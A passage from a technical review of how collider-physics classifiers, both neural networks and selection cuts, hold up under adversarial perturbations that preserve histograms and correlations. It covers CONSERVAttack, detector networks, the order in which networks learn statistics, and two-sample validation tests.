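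The comparison also measures the network's losses at a fixed background rejection, while the cuts keep their original thresholds and so lose both efficiency and rejection. A fair comparison would tighten the cuts until they recovered their original rejection. The quark–gluon rule is so close to random guessing that recovering 0.7 points of rejection would lower its efficiency by roughly 0.7 points. Its total loss would then be about 0.015 ± 0.006, no better than the network's 0.013 ± 0.003. For the missing-momentum rule, the total loss would be between 0.006 and 0.009, depending on how efficiency trades against rejection, compared with 0.011 for the network.

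### Problems with the quark–gluon rule as printed

The published quark–gluon rule classifies a jet as a quark jet if it has at most three tracks, a momentum dispersion below 2.5, and a girth that is either above 0.1 or above 0.5. The momentum dispersion is

$$p_TD=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i p_{T,i}^2}}{\sum_i p_{T,i}},$$

where $p_{T,i}$ is the transverse momentum of track $i$. It reaches its maximum of 1 when a single track carries all the momentum, so a limit of 2.5 excludes nothing.

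The girth condition is also odd. Its second alternative, a girth above 0.5, is redundant because any such jet already has a girth above 0.1. A girth above 0.5 is also impossible if all the tracks lie within 0.4 of the jet axis, the nominal radius of these jets. The rule therefore accepts jets with at most three tracks and a girth above 0.1. This favours broad jets, although Flek and colleagues say the thresholds should reflect the narrower shape of quark jets. The rule may be misprinted, and the one they ran may differ.

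Whatever its exact form, the rule barely separates the classes. It accepts 57.1% of quark jets and 50.9% of gluon jets, a difference of 6.2 percentage points. After the perturbation the difference is 4.7 points, about a quarter less, although the error on that fraction is large. At the same background rejection, the network's difference falls from 28.5 to 27.2 points, about 5%. This task therefore offers little support for the idea that cuts are more robust.

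The top-quark rule did better, perhaps partly because of how it is defined. Flek and colleagues list no uncertainty for the number of jets, so the perturbation probably could not change it. If the rule counts jets above 40 GeV, as the network's input does, then any event with three such jets also passes the 40 GeV cut on the second jet. In that case, the events whose classification could change would mostly be those with a leading jet close to 60 GeV, and there may be few of them.

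### Perturbations designed for a different classifier

A more basic objection to the comparison is that the search follows the network's gradients, so the perturbations were designed to harm the network rather than the cuts. Some of them may also have harmed the cuts, since both use the jet momenta, but the search did not target events near the cuts' thresholds.

Perturbations can change fewer decisions when they were built for a different classifier. In one test, Bechtle and colleagues trained the same Higgs-boson network several times with different starting values, built perturbations for each version and tried them on the others. These changed about 70% of decisions on average, compared with 89% when the perturbations were built for the network being tested. The 70% slightly overstates the effect of perturbations built for other versions, because the average includes some built for the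 tested network. A set of cuts differs from a network far more than these versions differ from each other.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and so decides by thresholds. On a dataset of web addresses, perturbations built for neural networks did much less harm to XGBoost than perturbations built for XGBoost itself. On loan data, some of the perturbations built for neural networks did just as much harm. A small loss under perturbations built for another model is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

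A fair test would build one perturbed sample for the network and another for the cuts, with the same histogram penalty and limits on momentum changes, and run both classifiers on both samples. It would hold the background rejection fixed for both classifiers and recompute quantities such as the number of jets after changing the momenta.

The existing search cannot do this directly, because a sharp threshold has no slope except at the threshold itself. Hance and Robles (2025), in *Learning Selection Cuts With Gradients*, solved the same problem for a different purpose, which was to find good cuts automatically. They replaced each sharp step with a smooth curve and multiplied the curves together:

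$$s(x)=\prod_k \frac{1}{1+e^{-n(w_kx_k+b_k)}} .$$

Here $w_k$ is +1 or −1 and sets the direction of cut $k$, $b_k$ sets its position, and a larger $n$ makes the step sharper. They found that $n=15$ approximated sharp cuts well for features rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The search could use the slopes of this smooth score to perturb the events, then apply the original sharp cuts to the perturbed events.

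Another option is to search for exchanges directly, by looking, for every accepted event just above a threshold, for a rejected event just below it that also fails another cut, and swapping their values. The search method matters because one unsuited to thresholds can make a fragile classifier look safe. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026), XGBoost kept an average accuracy of 98% on phishing data under a search that estimates slopes, but only 36% under one that tries random changes and keeps the harmful ones.

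The study doesn't give the number of events near the thresholds, so estimating how much efficiency the top-quark cuts might lose in such a test requires an assumption. Suppose that for each GeV just above 60 GeV, 1% of top-quark events have a leading jet there and pass all the other cuts. If there are enough rejected events to balance the histogram, moves of up to one uncertainty scale could then lower efficiency by about 1.2 points, and moves of up to three scales by about 3.8 points. The network lost two points, so the cuts could conceivably lose a similar amount.

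Physicists could also use perturbations that aren't designed to target a particular classifier. In *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (2024), the ATLAS collaboration applied the same physically motivated variations to several networks that identify jets from energetic top quarks. One network used 15 quantities computed from each jet, and the others used its individual particles. The most accurate networks had the largest uncertainties, which supports a link between accuracy and sensitivity, although ATLAS calls its uncertainty estimates approximate. The comparison doesn't include a cut-based rule, and adding one would make it more useful.

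### What cuts offer and what they cost

The histogram penalty gives the cuts a further advantage because it limits changes to the distributions that single thresholds depend on. This makes the experiment less informative about cuts in general, but the advantage is real in practice. Physicists check these histograms, so a rule that depends on little else is safer from errors that pass the check. With three cuts, they can also count the events in all eight combinations of passing and failing. No comparably small table covers everything that the score of a 12-input network might depend on.

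Hance and Robles add that a set of cuts accepts a single connected region, whereas deep networks often accept separate regions that can depend on the details of training. They suggest that the efficiency of a single region may be easier to calibrate when the simulation is imperfect.

But the cuts lose much more signal. At the same background rejection, the top-quark cuts accept 39.4% of the signal, while the network accepts 60.0%, or 58.0% after the perturbation. Such a gap may not come entirely from dependence between features. Hance and Robles tested their cuts on artificial data with ten independent features, and the cuts still performed worse than a simple weighted sum. Cuts reject an event that fails any one threshold, however signal-like its other features are, whereas a weighted sum lets strong features make up for a weak one.

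Whether the extra signal is worth the risk depends on the measurement. Suppose physicists want to measure how often top-quark pairs occur, there is no background, and they know the efficiency of the cuts exactly. For the network, they treat the two-point loss as the standard deviation of its efficiency, an uncertainty of 3.3%. With $N$ top-quark events before selection, the relative errors are

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.394N}}\quad\text{for the cuts and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{1}{0.600N}+0.033^2}\quad\text{for the network.}$$

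The network and the cuts are equally precise at about 780 events. Below that number, the network is more precise despite its uncertain efficiency, because it keeps more of the scarce signal. Above it, the cuts are more precise under these assumptions. The assumptions favor the cuts, because real cuts also have an uncertain efficiency, and the network's two-point loss comes from a search for harmful changes rather than a measured error in the simulation.

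## What network size, training length and input type contribute

In the top-quark study, the networks lost more performance than the cuts did, which suggests that flexible classifiers are more sensitive. Among the three networks, however, the smallest lost the most AUC. Flek and colleagues conclude that how widely a network spreads its decision over its inputs matters more than its number of adjustable parameters.

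| Network | Adjustable parameters | Loss of AUC | Loss as a share of AUC above 0.5 | Loss as a share of signal efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark or W pairs | About 7,000 | 0.027 ± 0.001 | 7.9 ± 0.3% | 3.3 ± 0.8% |
| Quark or gluon jets | About 100,000 | 0.012 ± 0.003 | 5.9 ± 1.5% | 1.6 ± 0.4% |
| Missing transverse momentum | About 400,000 | 0.010 ± 0.004 | 6.0 ± 2.4% | 2.2 ± 0.8% |

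The last two columns divide each loss by the performance the network could lose. On that scale, the two larger networks' AUC losses differ from the smallest network's by about one standard error. In signal efficiency, the middle-sized network loses the smallest share. These numbers do not establish a trend with size in either direction.

The networks also differ in their tasks, inputs and uncertainty scales, and the search took fewer and smaller steps against the transformer. If these steps are in units of the uncertainty scale, the search could move each transformer input by at most 0.3 times its scale, compared with 0.73 times for the other networks. The transformer's larger momentum uncertainties only partly offset this difference. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train networks with 7,000, 100,000 and 400,000 parameters on the same 12 features and attack each with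 the same settings.

### Whether many inputs dilute a perturbation

Flek and colleagues attribute the trend to redundancy. The top-quark network relies on a few dominant features, so it has little other information to use when these shift. The graph network and the transformer combine many tracks, and a small change to each track is "effectively diluted".

Redundancy protects against independent errors because they partly cancel. The average of 50 equally reliable measurements has a typical error about seven times smaller than that of a single one. But if a search pushes all the measurements in the same direction by the same amount, their average moves by that amount too, so redundancy offers no protection.

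More inputs can make a network more susceptible to small perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the susceptibility of untrained networks grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and Stein and colleagues also expect networks with more inputs to be more susceptible.

The number of inputs alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a classifier is to small perturbations, because extra inputs can also separate the classes better. Suppose two classifiers have independent inputs with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. One uses a single strong input, whose average differs by 1 between signal and background. The other adds up 400 weak inputs, whose averages each differ by 0.05. The sum has a standard deviation of 20 and its class averages differ by 20, so both classifiers are equally accurate. If every input of the signal events shifts by 0.02 towards the background,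 the distance between the class averages falls by 2% for the single input and by 40% for the sum.

A classifier's vulnerability depends on how large the permitted perturbation is relative to the separation each input provides between classes. A classifier that combines many weak signals is vulnerable even if no single signal is important. The 400 inputs could also be products of features, whose averages can change while every feature's histogram stays the same. A network that finds more of these weak signals gains accuracy, but small perturbations can erase them more easily than they can erase a strong difference between classes.

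### Networks of different sizes on the same task

In *The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging*, Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025) varied network size while keeping the task and inputs fixed. They trained networks on jets simulated with Pythia, using only each particle's transverse momentum and two angles, and then measured how much the AUC changed on jets simulated with Herwig. In both tasks they tested, distinguishing quark jets from gluon jets and identifying energetic top quarks, the more accurate and complex networks tended to depend more on the simulator. Gambhir and colleagues call complexity "a primary driver" of this trade-off.

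Switching simulators also changes the distributions of individual features, so this experiment measures sensitivity to simulation differences in general, not just to changes in the dependence between features.

A case study by Gambhir and colleagues shows how much network size mattered. It used two particle flow networks, which process each particle separately, add up the results and classify the jet from these sums. The small network used 8 sums and 50 nodes per hidden layer, and the large one used 128 sums and 250 nodes. Both estimated the share of quark jets in a mixed sample. "Calibrated" estimates were made after additional networks reweighted the jets to make the two simulations agree.

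| True quark share | Network | Estimate on Pythia jets | Estimate on Herwig jets | Calibrated estimate on Herwig jets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Large | 49.0 ± 0.5% | 29.6 ± 0.7% | 52.9 ± 0.6% |
| 50% | Small | 50.4 ± 1.3% | 33.6 ± 1.6% | 47.8 ± 1.7% |
| 25% | Large | 25.3 ± 0.5% | 12.5 ± 0.5% | 30.5 ± 0.6% |
| 25% | Small | 25.8 ± 1.3% | 15.7 ± 1.4% | 26.8 ± 1.3% |

For the sample with 50% quark jets, switching to Herwig lowered the large network's estimate by 19 points and the small network's by 17. For the other sample, the drops were 13 and 10 points. The small network therefore already had most of the bias, and the larger size added less than three points.

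Gambhir and colleagues classify the large network as biased after calibration and the small one as unbiased. In the 50% sample, the classifications differ mainly because of precision. The calibrated estimates are off by similar amounts, 2.9 points for the large network and 2.2 for the small one, but the small network's statistical error is much larger. The 25% sample gives better evidence of a difference in bias, with errors of 5.5 points for the large network and 1.8 for the small one. However, the reweighting networks were the same sizes as the classifiers, so some of this difference may come from the calibration.

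In another experiment, small networks were trained to reproduce a large network's scores instead of the true labels. In the examples shown, they became more accurate than ordinary networks of the same size but also more dependent on the simulator, so a network can become more sensitive without having more parameters.

*Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* also shows that parameter count is a poor guide to the size of a network's uncertainties. ParticleNet, a graph network with about 765,000 parameters and an AUC of 0.961, had larger uncertainties than an energy flow network with about 959,000 parameters and an AUC of 0.894. The energy flow network was designed to give low-momentum particles little influence. ResNet 50, the largest network at 1.5 million parameters, had the lowest AUC (0.872) and still had large uncertainties, so poor accuracy does not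 guarantee robustness.

Evidence from ATLAS's networks for identifying the type of quark behind a jet is mixed. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025) reports that GN2 depends on the choice of simulation program about as much as the older, much simpler DL1d does. However, Greif (2026), in *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section*, points out that the improvement in rejecting light jets has come with larger differences between real and simulated data. Both findings can hold, because they concern different measures of performance and because comparing simulation programs cannot reveal errors that the programs share.

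### Low-level and high-level inputs

Nachman and Shimmin called the risk "unstudied" in 2019. They compared two kinds of input for separating Z-boson jets, the signal, from ordinary jets. Each jet had up to 64 energy deposits, each with a transverse momentum and two angles, for a total of up to about 200 numbers.

The low-level network, a particle flow network, took these numbers directly as input and reached an AUC of 0.88. The high-level network first computed four quantities from them: the jet's transverse momentum, its angle to the beam, its mass and a measure of how much it looks like two merged jets, as a jet from a decaying Z boson should. It reached an AUC of 0.79. The low-level network performed better despite being smaller, with about 232,000 parameters to the high-level network's 298,000, based on their layer sizes.

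Nachman and Shimmin measured how much each classifier improves the statistical significance of a discovery. At their best thresholds, the low-level network improved significance by a factor of about 2.5 and the high-level network by about 1.5. The gradient attack on the signal jets reduced both factors by about 30%. At the threshold that was best before the attack, the high-level network's factor fell below 1, which means that using it would have lowered the significance.

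That attack adjusts every signal jet individually and leaves the background alone, which no simulation error would do. Nachman and Shimmin therefore also trained a perturbing network that applies one fixed rule to all jets. It receives a jet without its label and returns a slightly altered one, changing momenta by at most about 2% and angles by at most 0.02. They trained it to make the classifier score signal jets like background, with a penalty for any change in a background jet's mass, transverse momentum or score. They trained a separate perturbing network against each classifier and stopped if the background distributions changed too much.

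With this perturbation, physicists relying on the unperturbed simulation would overestimate the significance by about 25% for the low-level network and 15% for the high-level one. Since significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, making up for a 25% loss would take about 1.8 times as much data. The low-level network's greater sensitivity makes its expected result less reliable, but it would still improve significance by a factor of about 1.9, more than the high-level network did without any perturbation.

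As a control, Nachman and Shimmin again included random moves within the same range, but they show the result only as a curve, without a number.

They then imitated a physicist's check in a control region, where scores were low enough that it held at most 10% of the signal. They treated perturbed background jets as if they were real data and compared them with the unperturbed simulation using $\chi^2$, which should be close to the number of degrees of freedom if two histograms differ only by chance. The check would not have revealed the perturbation, since $\chi^2$ was 14.7 with 14 degrees of freedom for the classifier's score, 25.0 with 40 for the jet's transverse momentum and 37.8 with 40 for its mass.

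The training partly caused this agreement by penalizing changes to these same quantities in background jets. In signal jets, the mass distribution changed noticeably, but the control region contains too little signal for the change to be visible there. The experiment therefore does not show that a network can lose 25% while all the distributions within both classes stay the same.

The penalties also favoured the high-level network, which relied heavily on jet mass. Because the perturbing network didn't know which jets were signal, it could not freely change the mass of signal jets that resembled background. Under the gradient attack, which had no such restriction, both networks lost about 30%. The difference between 25% and 15% therefore doesn't mean that physics-motivated inputs are inherently more robust. They do have a practical advantage, because physicists can check four quantities much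 more thoroughly than the joint distribution of 200 numbers.

### Stopping the training early

Nachman and Shimmin also stopped training the low-level network early, when it matched the high-level network's performance. The perturbing network then had almost no effect on it, even less than on the high-level network. Its inputs and number of parameters had not changed, so neither can be enough to make a network fragile.

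Nachman and Shimmin's explanation is that the extra information that let the low-level network overtake the high-level one is more sensitive to small perturbations. This fits the example of 400 weak inputs, if a network learns the strong differences between the classes first and the faint ones later. But the evidence is limited, because they report exceptions that they attribute to the network's random starting values and don't say how many networks they trained.

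Stein and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different task and attack. They tested their jet classifier at many points during training and built new perturbations for each version. The perturbations changed the histograms by no more than the usual disagreement between data and simulation, which they put at 10–20%. As training continued, the AUC rose on the original jets and fell on the perturbed ones. At the end of training, the AUC for distinguishing bottom-quark jets from light jets was 0.946 without perturbation and 0.883 with it. At a threshold that lets through 1% of light jets, the perturbation reduced the share of bottom-quark jets identified from 73% to 60%.

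Longer training lowered accuracy on the perturbed jets, so higher accuracy on the original jets cannot fully explain the wider gap. When each version was tested on jets perturbed specifically to mislead it, the least-trained version performed best. A real simulation error would not be tailored to each version, so this result gives no reason to expect the least-trained version to do best on real data.

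A network can reach the same accuracy with less sensitivity to perturbations if it is trained differently. Stein and colleagues trained a network of the same design on perturbed jets. It matched the ordinary network's AUC of 0.946, and its performance fell much less under attack.

### The order in which networks learn statistics

Nachman and Shimmin's explanation assumes that networks learn coarse differences between classes before fine ones. Research on image networks supports a version of this. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) proposed that networks first use the mean of each input, then the covariances between pairs of inputs, and only later higher-order statistics, which describe the dependence that means and covariances do not capture.

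One experiment trained two copies of a common image network, one on small photographs in ten classes and the other on artificial images. The artificial images matched the means and covariances of each class but had no higher-order structure. When tested on real photographs, the two copies were equally accurate for about the first 50 training steps, so the network trained on real photographs was evidently not yet benefiting from anything beyond means and covariances. With more realistic artificial images from two other generators, the agreement lasted for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

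Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on artificial ones. For one artificial set, they drew each pixel's value independently from that pixel's distribution within the class, which preserves the histograms but removes the dependence between pixels. Early in training, networks classified these images well, and on some datasets better than real ones. Later, accuracy on these images fell, often below random guessing. Accuracy on images that also matched the real images' covariances peaked later and higher.

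Another test used real images whose pixel values had been adjusted so that each pixel's histogram matched that of a different class, while the correlations stayed largely intact. Between about 16 and 4,000 training steps, the networks tended to assign these images to the new class, most often after about 500 steps. This tendency had weakened by the end of training, at about 65,000 steps, because the networks had come to rely more on information that histograms do not contain.

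Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiments with networks of several sizes and found that size had a "remarkably small effect" on these curves. If the same is true of collider data, training length should be a better predictor than parameter count of how strongly a network relies on dependence between features.

More recent work finds the same order in other settings. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, separated the two kinds of information by describing images as sums of waves. In textures that look similar everywhere, the strengths of the waves determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and their relative positions carry the higher-order dependence. They trained a network to distinguish cotton from lace, then swapped the wave positions between the two classes in the test images. The swap had little effect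 on the network's accuracy early in training but reduced it later. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that image-generating networks start using higher-order correlations only after about 1,000 training steps.

Ricci and colleagues also proved that learning higher-order information can take a very large number of examples. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the classes differ only in the positions of the waves, the number of examples a one-neuron model needs grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of inputs, so ten times as many inputs require more than a thousand times as many examples. When the strengths of the waves vary as they do in natural images, the number of examples needed can grow only slightly faster than the number of inputs. A network may therefore learn higher-order information early or late, depending on the other correlations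 in its data.

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) edited training data so that all classes had the same means and covariances. Even without this simpler information, some networks learned to use higher-order statistics to tell the classes apart after many passes through the data.

These findings make one half of Nachman and Shimmin's explanation plausible, that the accuracy a network gains late in training comes from finer dependence between its inputs. They do not show the other half, that small perturbations destroy this dependence more easily. For example, the positions of the waves in an image determine its edges, and a sharp edge easily survives a slight change in every pixel.

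What counts as simple also depends on the inputs. For the high-level jet network, the jet mass $m$ is a single feature. For the low-level network, it is approximately

$$m^2 \approx \sum_{i<j} p_{T,i}\,p_{T,j}\,\Delta R_{ij}^2,$$

where $p_{T,i}$ is the transverse momentum of deposit $i$ and $\Delta R_{ij}$ is the angular distance between deposits $i$ and $j$. This combines momenta and angles from every pair of deposits, so a low-level network may learn the mass later than some less useful property of the jet. The results on images therefore cannot tell us what the early-stopped jet network had learned.

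Physicists could test the effect of training length by saving a jet classifier at regular intervals during training and testing each version on three samples: the original jets, jets with each feature shuffled separately within each class, and jets with small perturbations that leave each feature's histogram unchanged. If Nachman and Shimmin are right, the small perturbations should reduce accuracy more as the gap between accuracy on the original jets and on the shuffled jets widens.

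The order of learning may have another cause. *Position* (2026), a paper on why researchers should study how networks change during training, suggests that networks may learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in natural data tend to be simple. If so, stopping training early would mainly protect a jet classifier against simulation errors in rare patterns. An error in a common pattern could still mislead it, even if the pattern involved many features.

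## Which validation checks miss the shift and which reveal it

A perturbation can leave every feature's histogram unchanged and still alter the correlation matrix. It can also pass checks on both and fail one that uses all the features together. In three studies, overlapping groups of physicists built perturbations to pass different sets of checks, and comparing these perturbations shows what each check can miss.

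### Histograms

The Random Distribution Shuffle Attack, published in 2025, replaces an event's values with random draws from the pooled histograms until the network's decision changes. It misled all six networks that Flek and colleagues tested. Two of them classified particle collisions or jets. The other four recognized handwritten digits, identified people's activities from phone sensors, predicted rain in Australia, and predicted deaths in intensive care. The attack's fooling ratio, which counts only events the network initially classified correctly, rose with the number of replaced features.

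To measure how much a histogram changed, they used the Jensen–Shannon distance. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of events in bin $k$ before and after the perturbation, and $m_k$ is the average of the two, the distance is

$$D_{JS}=\sqrt{\frac12\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\frac12\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}}.$$

The distance is zero for identical histograms. For small changes, it is roughly the typical relative change in a bin divided by $\sqrt8$. The two physics networks had average distances of around 0.01, so a typical bin gained or lost about 3% of its events. LowProFool, an older method that limits the changes to each event but ignores the histograms, typically produced distances two to ten times as large.

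The histograms change slightly because the procedure keeps the first draw that alters the decision, which favours values typical of another class.

A correlation matrix easily reveals this perturbation because the procedure destroys the correlations among the features it replaces. A drop in correlation from 0.5 to zero is noticeable in a few dozen events, so validation would probably detect a simulation error of this kind.

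### Correlation matrices

Bechtle and colleagues designed their search, which they call CONSERVAttack, to pass this second check too. It measures the change in the correlation matrix $C$ by

$$\Delta_F=\frac{\lVert C_{\text{perturbed}}-C_{\text{original}}\rVert_F}{\lVert C_{\text{original}}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For each feature of an event, the search works as follows:

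1. Find the direction in which a small change raises the network's loss.
2. List candidate changes in that direction, starting from a minimum size and increasing in regular steps. Alternatively, spread the candidates evenly up to the largest or smallest value that the feature takes anywhere in the dataset.
3. Calculate $D_{JS}$ and $\Delta_F$ for the whole dataset after each candidate change.
4. Apply the candidate with the smallest $\alpha D_{JS}+\beta\Delta_F$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights, or leave the feature alone if every candidate exceeds a limit on the damage from a single change.

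The search repeats this ten times. It never asks which candidate raises the loss most, because every candidate already points in a harmful direction. For each of two tasks, Bechtle and colleagues trained ten networks and perturbed the events separately for each:

| Task | Features | Average fooling ratio | $D_{JS}$ | $\Delta_F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs bosons or background | 30 | 0.89 | Below 0.02 in nine of ten runs | Below 0.2 |
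| Jets from top quarks or W bosons | 87 | 0.675 | 0.045 on average | 0.182 on average |

A distance of 0.02 means a typical bin changes by about 6%, and 0.045 means about 13%. A 13% change is within the 10–20% that Stein and colleagues regard as the usual disagreement between data and simulation.

The small values of $\Delta_F$ understate how much the correlations changed. The matrix for the jet task has 87 ones on its diagonal, which never change but make the denominator at least $\sqrt{87}=9.3$. A $\Delta_F$ of 0.182 therefore corresponds to a typical change of at least 0.02 in the other entries. Between two independent samples of 10,000 events, a typical entry would differ by at most about 0.014 by chance. A change of 0.02 in one correlation would be unremarkable, but a formal test combining all 3,741 pairs could probably detect the pattern. Bechtle and colleagues describe the changes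 as within the expected statistical uncertainties, but they relied on visual inspection and set no threshold for significance.

These fooling ratios far exceed the 2–3% in the top-quark study because CONSERVAttack doesn't use measurement uncertainty to limit how far an individual event can move. Suppose two events have leading jets of 40 and 120 GeV. Swapping the two values leaves the histogram unchanged, and suitable swaps elsewhere can restore the correlations. But the 40 GeV jet has moved by 80 GeV, which is 100 times the uncertainty scale that the top-quark study assumes for it, while that study allows shifts of at most three times the scale. A high fooling ratio under CONSERVAttack therefore shows how little histograms and correlations constrain a classifier's decisions, but not that a plausible mismeasurement could change so many of them.

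### A ring around the signal

Bechtle and colleagues illustrated the search with a two-feature example. The signal events form a round cloud at the origin, and the background events form a ring around it. The two features are uncorrelated within each class, so a correlation matrix does not show the ring.

Perturbing only the background events changed the class of 35.4% of them. Many of the events that moved into the centre came from where the ring crosses an axis. An event there already has one feature close to zero, so changing only the other feature can move it to the centre.

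In this example, however, the background histograms changed noticeably. Bechtle and colleagues attribute this to the small number of features. A more specific reason is that the best classifier for a ring depends on the squared distance from the origin, $x_1^2+x_2^2$, and the histograms of the two features fix the mean of this additive score. If 35% of the background moved all the way to the centre while the histograms stayed the same, the remaining events would have to move outwards to about 1.24 times the ring's radius. Moving them there would not help the search, because it would make them easier to recognize as background.

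### Nonlinear dependence between pairs

The distance correlation can reveal nonlinear relations because it is zero only if two features are independent. It measures how strongly large differences in one feature go with large differences in the other, across all pairs of events. It would detect the dependence between a feature and its square in the earlier example, where the Pearson correlation is zero.

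Bechtle and colleagues replaced the limit on Pearson correlations in their search with one on distance correlations, which take far more computation. After a change to one value, updating the Pearson correlations takes a number of operations proportional to the number of features $d$, while recomputing the distance correlations takes about $d^2n^2$ operations for $n$ events. For 30 features and 1,000 events, that is roughly 900 million operations instead of 30. They therefore used only 2,500 perturbed events for training and 1,000 for testing, and repeated the Pearson version with equally small samples for comparison. The distance-correlation version changed substantially fewer decisions than the Pearson version, so the stricter check rules out some harmful perturbations.

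A table of distance correlations still records only the strength of each pairwise relation, not its form. Reversing the sign of one feature doesn't change its distance correlation with any other, so the table would miss a switch from +0.5 to −0.5 in the correlation between two features, although a Pearson correlation matrix would reveal it. The table also omits dependence that appears only among three or more features. Bechtle and colleagues argue that nonlinear correlations can't be the only reason their original search works, partly because a detector recognizes both kinds of perturbation equally well. This argument is weak because the new limit leaves so much nonlinear dependence free to change.

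### Detectors trained on known perturbations

Physicists can train a second network to distinguish original events from perturbed ones, without choosing a statistic in advance. Bechtle and colleagues gave each detector the same layers as the Higgs classifier. They tested it on events that the search had perturbed to mislead other networks of the same design, removed the events it flagged, and recalculated the fooling ratio. The ratio fell from about 0.70 without a detector to between 0.05 and 0.08. The detectors therefore caught around nine in ten of the harmful changes, even though the histograms and correlations had stayed similar.

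The detector needed many examples to remove the changed decisions. When Bechtle and colleagues reduced the training sample for the study of distance correlations, it removed far fewer of them. Its AUC rose noticeably as they added training events.

A detector also flags some unperturbed events. In the ring example, it flagged 57% of the perturbed background events and 21% of the originals. Perturbed background and genuine signal overlap at the centre of the ring, so no detector can remove the background there without losing some signal. These losses would matter if physicists used the detector to filter data as well as to diagnose a simulation.

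As an alternative defence, Bechtle and colleagues added perturbed events to the classifier's training data and retrained it, repeating this ten times with different search settings. In the Higgs task, the fooling ratio fell from about 0.70 to an average of 0.20 over the ten rounds, or to 0.15 with the best round for each network. The second figure is optimistic because they chose the best rounds by their test results. The test events were also designed to mislead the original networks, so a new search against the retrained ones might find other weaknesses.

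### The detector on real collisions

Bechtle and colleagues then applied the jet-task detector, which they had trained only on simulated events, to real collisions that CMS recorded in 2012. If, for a network trained on simulation, real events differed from simulated events in the way perturbed events do, the detector should have flagged more of the real ones. It accepted almost the same share of both, about 80% even at strict thresholds, although the share varied more between training runs for real events.

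They conclude that simulation and data do not differ substantially in ways that would make real events look adversarial. The test can't rule out other differences, because the detector had learned to recognize the traces of one search algorithm, and an ordinary simulation error may leave none of these. The real events also came from a sample that CMS selected for containing a muon, which includes many collisions other than the simulated top-quark and W pairs. The detector still accepted these events at the same rate, which suggests that it is insensitive to some real differences.

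Bechtle and colleagues also looked for unperturbed simulated events that the detector flagged repeatedly. Over ten training runs, more events than expected were flagged two, three or four times. They calculated the expected numbers by assuming that every event has the same chance of a false alarm. But events near the edge of a distribution are harder for almost any classifier, so some excess would arise even if the simulation had no flaw.

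### When a detector finds nothing

In the top-quark study, Flek and colleagues also trained a detector, with the same architecture as the classifier, to distinguish original from perturbed events. It reached an AUC of 0.495 ± 0.002. They take this as evidence that the two samples are statistically indistinguishable, but the samples must differ at least enough to account for the damage to the classifier.

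The relevant measure is the total variation distance between two distributions: the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any set of events. Let $TV_S$ be this distance between the original and perturbed signal events, and $TV_B$ the same for the background. For a fixed network, the AUC is the average, over signal events, of the share of background events with a lower score. This share always lies between 0 and 1, so replacing the original signal events with the perturbed ones changes the average by at most $TV_S$. Replacing the background events changes it by at most $TV_B$. Together,

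$$\big|\text{AUC}_{\text{original}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{perturbed}}\big|\;\le\;TV_S+TV_B.$$

The top-quark network's AUC fell by 0.027, so at least one of the two distances must be 0.0135 or more. An ideal detector, which knows both distributions exactly, has an AUC of at least

$$\frac12+\frac{TV}{2}.$$

An ideal detector would therefore reach about 0.507 or higher in at least one class. If the perturbation had changed only the top-quark events, the minimum for that class would be about 0.514.

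Flek and colleagues describe the detectors' AUC as close to 0.5 in all cases but report a value only for top-quark events. Either most of the change is in the W-pair events, or the detector missed a real difference. The reported value is also 2.5 standard errors below 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector ranked the test events slightly in the wrong order, so the quoted error probably omits some source of variation.

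An AUC of 0.507 would be hard to establish in practice. With 5,000 events in each of two independent samples, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.006. Even an ideal detector would need about 30,000 events in each sample for 0.507 to be three standard errors above chance. A trained detector also has to learn the difference from a limited sample. In the study, the overlap between the original and perturbed samples reduces the standard error, but real and simulated collisions do not overlap in this way.

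A detector's failure to tell two samples apart is weak evidence that they are indistinguishable. This matters because Flek and colleagues propose an AUC compatible with 0.5 as a condition for accepting a perturbed sample, and a detector trained on too little data would make that condition easier to meet.

The inequality also helps explain why Bechtle and colleagues' detector succeeded. A similar argument shows that, with equal numbers of signal and background events, a classifier's accuracy can fall by at most the average of $TV_S$ and $TV_B$. A search that turns most correct decisions into wrong ones must therefore change the distribution of at least one class greatly, which gives a detector a much larger difference to find.

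Even a large difference can disappear if the detector is run on signal and background together. In the earlier parity-rule example, the product of the three features is +1 half the time in an equal mixture of signal and background, whatever the rule's accuracy. If the accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the total variation distance is 0.1 within each class but exactly zero for the mixture, so no detector could find the change without the class label of each event.

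### Two-sample tests

A statistical two-sample test measures the difference between two sets of events and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. Physicists have recently studied such tests for networks that imitate computationally intensive simulations, where they also need to know whether an artificial sample has the right joint distribution.

*Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) warns that the result of a $\chi^2$ test on binned counts depends on the binning and the sample size. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that binning all features at once quickly becomes impossible. Ten bins for each of 12 features would make a trillion cells, nearly all empty.

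Some tests avoid bins by using distances between events. Stone (2026), in *PTED*, presents software for a test based on the energy distance,

$$D^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert,$$

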